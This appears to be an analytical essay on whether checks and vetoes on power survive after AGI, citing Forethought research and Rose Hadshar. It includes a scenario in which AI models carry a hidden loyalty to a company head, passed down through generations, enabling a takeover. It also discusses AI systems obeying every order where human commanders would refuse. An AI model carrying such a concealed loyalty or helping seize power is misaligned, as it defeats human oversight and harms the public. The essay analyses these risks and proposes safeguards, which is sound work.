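A regime can become safer every year and still not be permanent. Suppose its rulers have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the yearly risk keeps falling, and the rulers have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but they will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk per period halves each time, they have an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

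MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the long-run value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, not the result of a model. His colleague Rose Hadshar, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says she is generally sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, because people may fail to imagine what will change. But she thinks extreme concentration of power would be bad enough even if it lasted only ten or a hundred years.

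### What could end the freeze

One actor might become so strong that it no longer needs the others' consent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion. Hadshar describes a company or country that grows until it produces 99 per cent of the world's output. Other countries might keep their legal vetoes, but they would have nothing that the dominant company or country needed.

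An actor could also bypass the vetoes in secret. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, the head of an AI company gives its models a hidden loyalty to him, and each generation of models passes this loyalty on to the next. If governments and armies come to depend on these models, he can later take control of those institutions. This would end the division of power, but the new status quo might last longer than the old one. Hadshar notes that rival powers helped to bring down both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and a single global power would have no rivals.

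Vetoes may also lose their force without anyone seizing power. A court or parliament can stop a government only if officials and soldiers act on its decision. In 2024, South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably prevented something worse. If AI systems that follow every order replaced the commanders, a future president would not face this obstacle. Citizens would also lose influence if nobody needed their work, because strikes would have no effect and the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

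Hadshar compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway's strong institutions may explain why it has stayed democratic, but so may its lower dependence on oil, and she expects AI eventually to provide nearly all government revenue. She does not expect the United States to abolish the vote, but she worries that a few people would control the choice of candidates and the decisions that mattered.

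### Checks and balances at the speed of AI

The checks on power in today's governments developed over centuries, and Hadshar doubts that they will automatically work when AI systems make decisions much faster than people can. Checks that operate after the fact are most at risk. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and a court can review 20. If the court can only overturn decisions after the agency has carried them out, 99.8 per cent will go unreviewed. If the agency needs the court's consent first, it can lawfully make only 20 decisions a day. A requirement of prior consent therefore still works at this speed, but it holds up so many decisions that the government will have a strong reason to abolish it.

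AI could also strengthen these checks. Forethought says AI systems are in principle easier to audit than officials, because they leave records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. It suggests comprehensive logs of government AI use, AI systems that follow the law as well as instructions, and weapons that need authorisation from several people. Legislatures and courts could use AI to keep up with the executive. Armies also tend to adopt new technology slowly, but Hadshar finds this less reassuring than it sounds, because an army with little experience of vetting AI might suddenly have to adopt it fast.

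These measures could preserve formal vetoes, but governments have to adopt them before becoming dependent on AI. The measures are also hard to carry out if one company's models are far ahead, since only those models may be able to check themselves. Some remedies weaken one check while strengthening another. According to Qureshi, who conducted the interview, Hadshar worries that audits for hidden loyalties might stop a company from seizing power but also stop it from disabling its systems when a government misuses them.

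Not everyone wants to preserve every existing obstacle to change. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check on a president. A slow official can delay an unlawful order, but can also delay a lawful one that voters support.

### Converging aims and an intolerable status quo

A freeze could also end by consent if the veto players came to want similar things. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people are unlikely to converge on a single view of the best future, even with help from superintelligent advisers. People now agree that health and wealth are valuable partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for, and may disagree much more. Moorhouse and MacAskill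 compare moral reflection to walking from a shared starting point, where people are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

But veto players can leave a bad status quo without agreeing on the best future. Under the half-space condition, they need only one direction in which a small step benefits them all. AI could help them find one by settling questions of fact. If ten governments disagree about a ban because they disagree about how dangerous a technology is, better forecasts could persuade several of them at once, even if their values still differed widely.

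Policy drift can also end a freeze by making the status quo worse for everyone. MacAskill expects AGI to compress many technological changes into years or decades, and change to slow afterwards as fewer discoveries remain. If so, a rule that veto players freeze early in this period faces the fastest drift, and they may soon all want to replace it. A rule still in force at technological maturity would be much harder to replace. Drift cannot end the freeze if an AI system enforces the content of the old rule, because the players could then no longer change it just by agreeing to.

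### The case for many vetoes

The main argument for vetoes is that some mistakes are permanent. A society that rejects a good reform can adopt it later, but it may never recover from a global dictatorship or a bad constitution that AI enforces.

Suppose that ten players each have a veto and judge proposals independently. Each backs a good change with a probability of 0.9, so all ten back it with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Each blocks a bad change with a probability of only 0.3, but one veto is enough, so together they stop it with a probability of

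1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

A single decision-maker with the same judgement would pass 90 per cent of good changes and stop only 30 per cent of bad ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, ten players do better than one when a bad change does more than about 0.82 times as much harm as a good change does good. If good proposals are nine times as common, that threshold rises to 7.4 times. The case for many vetoes is therefore strong for decisions that could be catastrophic and weak for ordinary reforms.

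Supporters of a good change can also try again. If all ten players reconsidered it from scratch every year, it would have an 88 per cent chance of passing within five years. Under the same assumption, a bad change would have about a 51 per cent chance of passing within 25 years. Vetoes may therefore only delay a permanent mistake, although a delay is valuable if people use it to learn more. In practice, a player who rejects a proposal one year will probably reject it the next, so repeated attempts help both sides less than this assumption implies.

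The assumption of independent judgement matters even more. Suppose that all ten players rely on the same information and reach the same verdict in some cases, but judge independently in the rest, and that each player is as accurate as before.

| Cases with one shared verdict | Chance a good change passes | Chance a bad change is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 20 per cent | 0.46 | 0.84 |
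| 50 per cent | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Shared errors let more good changes pass but remove most of the protection against bad ones. If all ten veto holders always reach the same verdict, they do no better than one. This could easily happen if ten governments asked the same AI model for advice. Hadshar expects people, including judges and journalists, to depend on AI to filter information they can no longer follow themselves. Giving veto holders different sources of advice may therefore protect against catastrophe better than adding more veto holders who share one source.

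Another argument for spreading power is that nobody knows which moral views are right. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone who holds the best view. If 1 per cent of people hold it, a randomly chosen group of ten has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, while a group of a thousand would almost certainly include one. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

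The risk of permanent mistakes is a reason for vetoes over actions, but it is a reason against vetoes over common rules when one actor can make the mistake alone, for example by claiming a star system, because a veto could block a rule that would prevent it.

### The case against many vetoes

The calculation treats a veto as an error of judgement, but players often block good changes because they would lose from them. If a reform helps nine players greatly and harms the tenth slightly, the tenth will veto it every time unless the others compensate it, and better information will not change that. Many vetoes therefore protect players who benefit from a bad status quo.

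The victims of a frozen status quo may have no veto. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that past movements against discrimination relied on oppressed groups to protest and persuade, which chickens in factory farms cannot do. Developers might also design digital minds that willingly accept servitude and never complain. Even if such treatment is wrong, ending it requires the consent of the people who profit from it.

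History gives some reason to doubt that consent would be enough. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, and the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government. With secure vetoes, the countries and the church could have refused. Moorhouse and MacAskill use these cases to show that people conform to those with power. But the same kind of pressure can spread bad values, and people today may call a change progress only because they grew up with its results. Vetoes protect a society against pressure to adopt either good or bad values, so their value depends on whether those applying the pressure tend to be right.

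Moral change also comes from new generations. Max Planck thought science usually advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill applies this view to ethics. If veto holders lived indefinitely or designed successors who shared their views, this source of change would disappear. Term limits would help, but the veto holders would have to accept them.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a stable institution could still allow improvement if it resisted all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It might permanently ban dictatorship while leaving most other questions open. They argue that some stability of this kind may be necessary, since without it somebody could eventually lock in bad values. This answers the objection that all lock-in prevents progress, but it does not help if the actors who benefit from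 a bad rule can veto the new institution.

### Bargaining from a poor default

Veto players who never agree on values might still trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such trade is the most likely route to a very good future. In their example, most people want a pleasant, familiar society, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. The deal works because the parties care about different things, as in the coalition that traded defence for social security. Two groups that want to use the same resources for slightly different purposes may have less to trade.

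AI could make such deals easier by finding them and making the contracts unbreakable. Tsebelis's model leaves out side payments, so it would then be a poorer guide to what veto players can change. Partly because of these arguments, MacAskill has raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1 per cent of its potential to between 5 and 10 per cent. The figures are rough, but they show that he expects trade to achieve only part of what is possible.

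Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the outcome of bargaining depends on how power is distributed and on what happens without an agreement. Suppose groups A and B could share 100 units of resources if they cooperated. Without a deal, A gets 80, B gets 10 and conflict wastes the remaining 10. If they split the gain equally, A ends up with 85 and B with 15, which leaves both better off but preserves the 70-unit gap between them. Had the default been 45 each, they would have ended up with 50 each.

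A default that is bad for everyone does less lasting damage. If two groups would each get 10 without a deal and 50 from an equal split, both have a strong reason to cooperate. Bargaining is therefore better at correcting wasteful defaults than unjust ones.

Bargaining can help those who are excluded from it only if some participant cares about them. Suppose the owners of digital minds treat them badly, better treatment would cost the owners 1 unit, and a minority would pay up to 5 units to secure it. A payment of 3 would satisfy both sides. But the minority would have to pay the owners to stop doing harm, when it would have paid nothing if the default already required good treatment. The owners might even create more suffering minds in the hope of further payments.

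Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such threats a major danger. In the example with A and B, if A could credibly commit to destroying B's 10 units, B's default would fall to zero. The gain from a deal would rise to 20, and splitting that gain equally would give A 90 and B 10. On moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness, even a few threats carried out could outweigh most of the good in the future. A law against threats would protect B, but A would have a reason to veto it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether all sides would accept such a law or keep to it.

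Abolishing vetoes would not solve this problem either, because a majority could then ban things that only a minority values, including the things that matter most. It would help to change the worst defaults before the vetoes that protect them become permanent. That may be easier while people are still fairly poor by future standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that many people would now settle for goods they quickly get enough of, but that once they are very rich they may want ever more resources and be harder to satisfy. An early deal would be easier to reach, but the people making it would have had less time to work out what they value.
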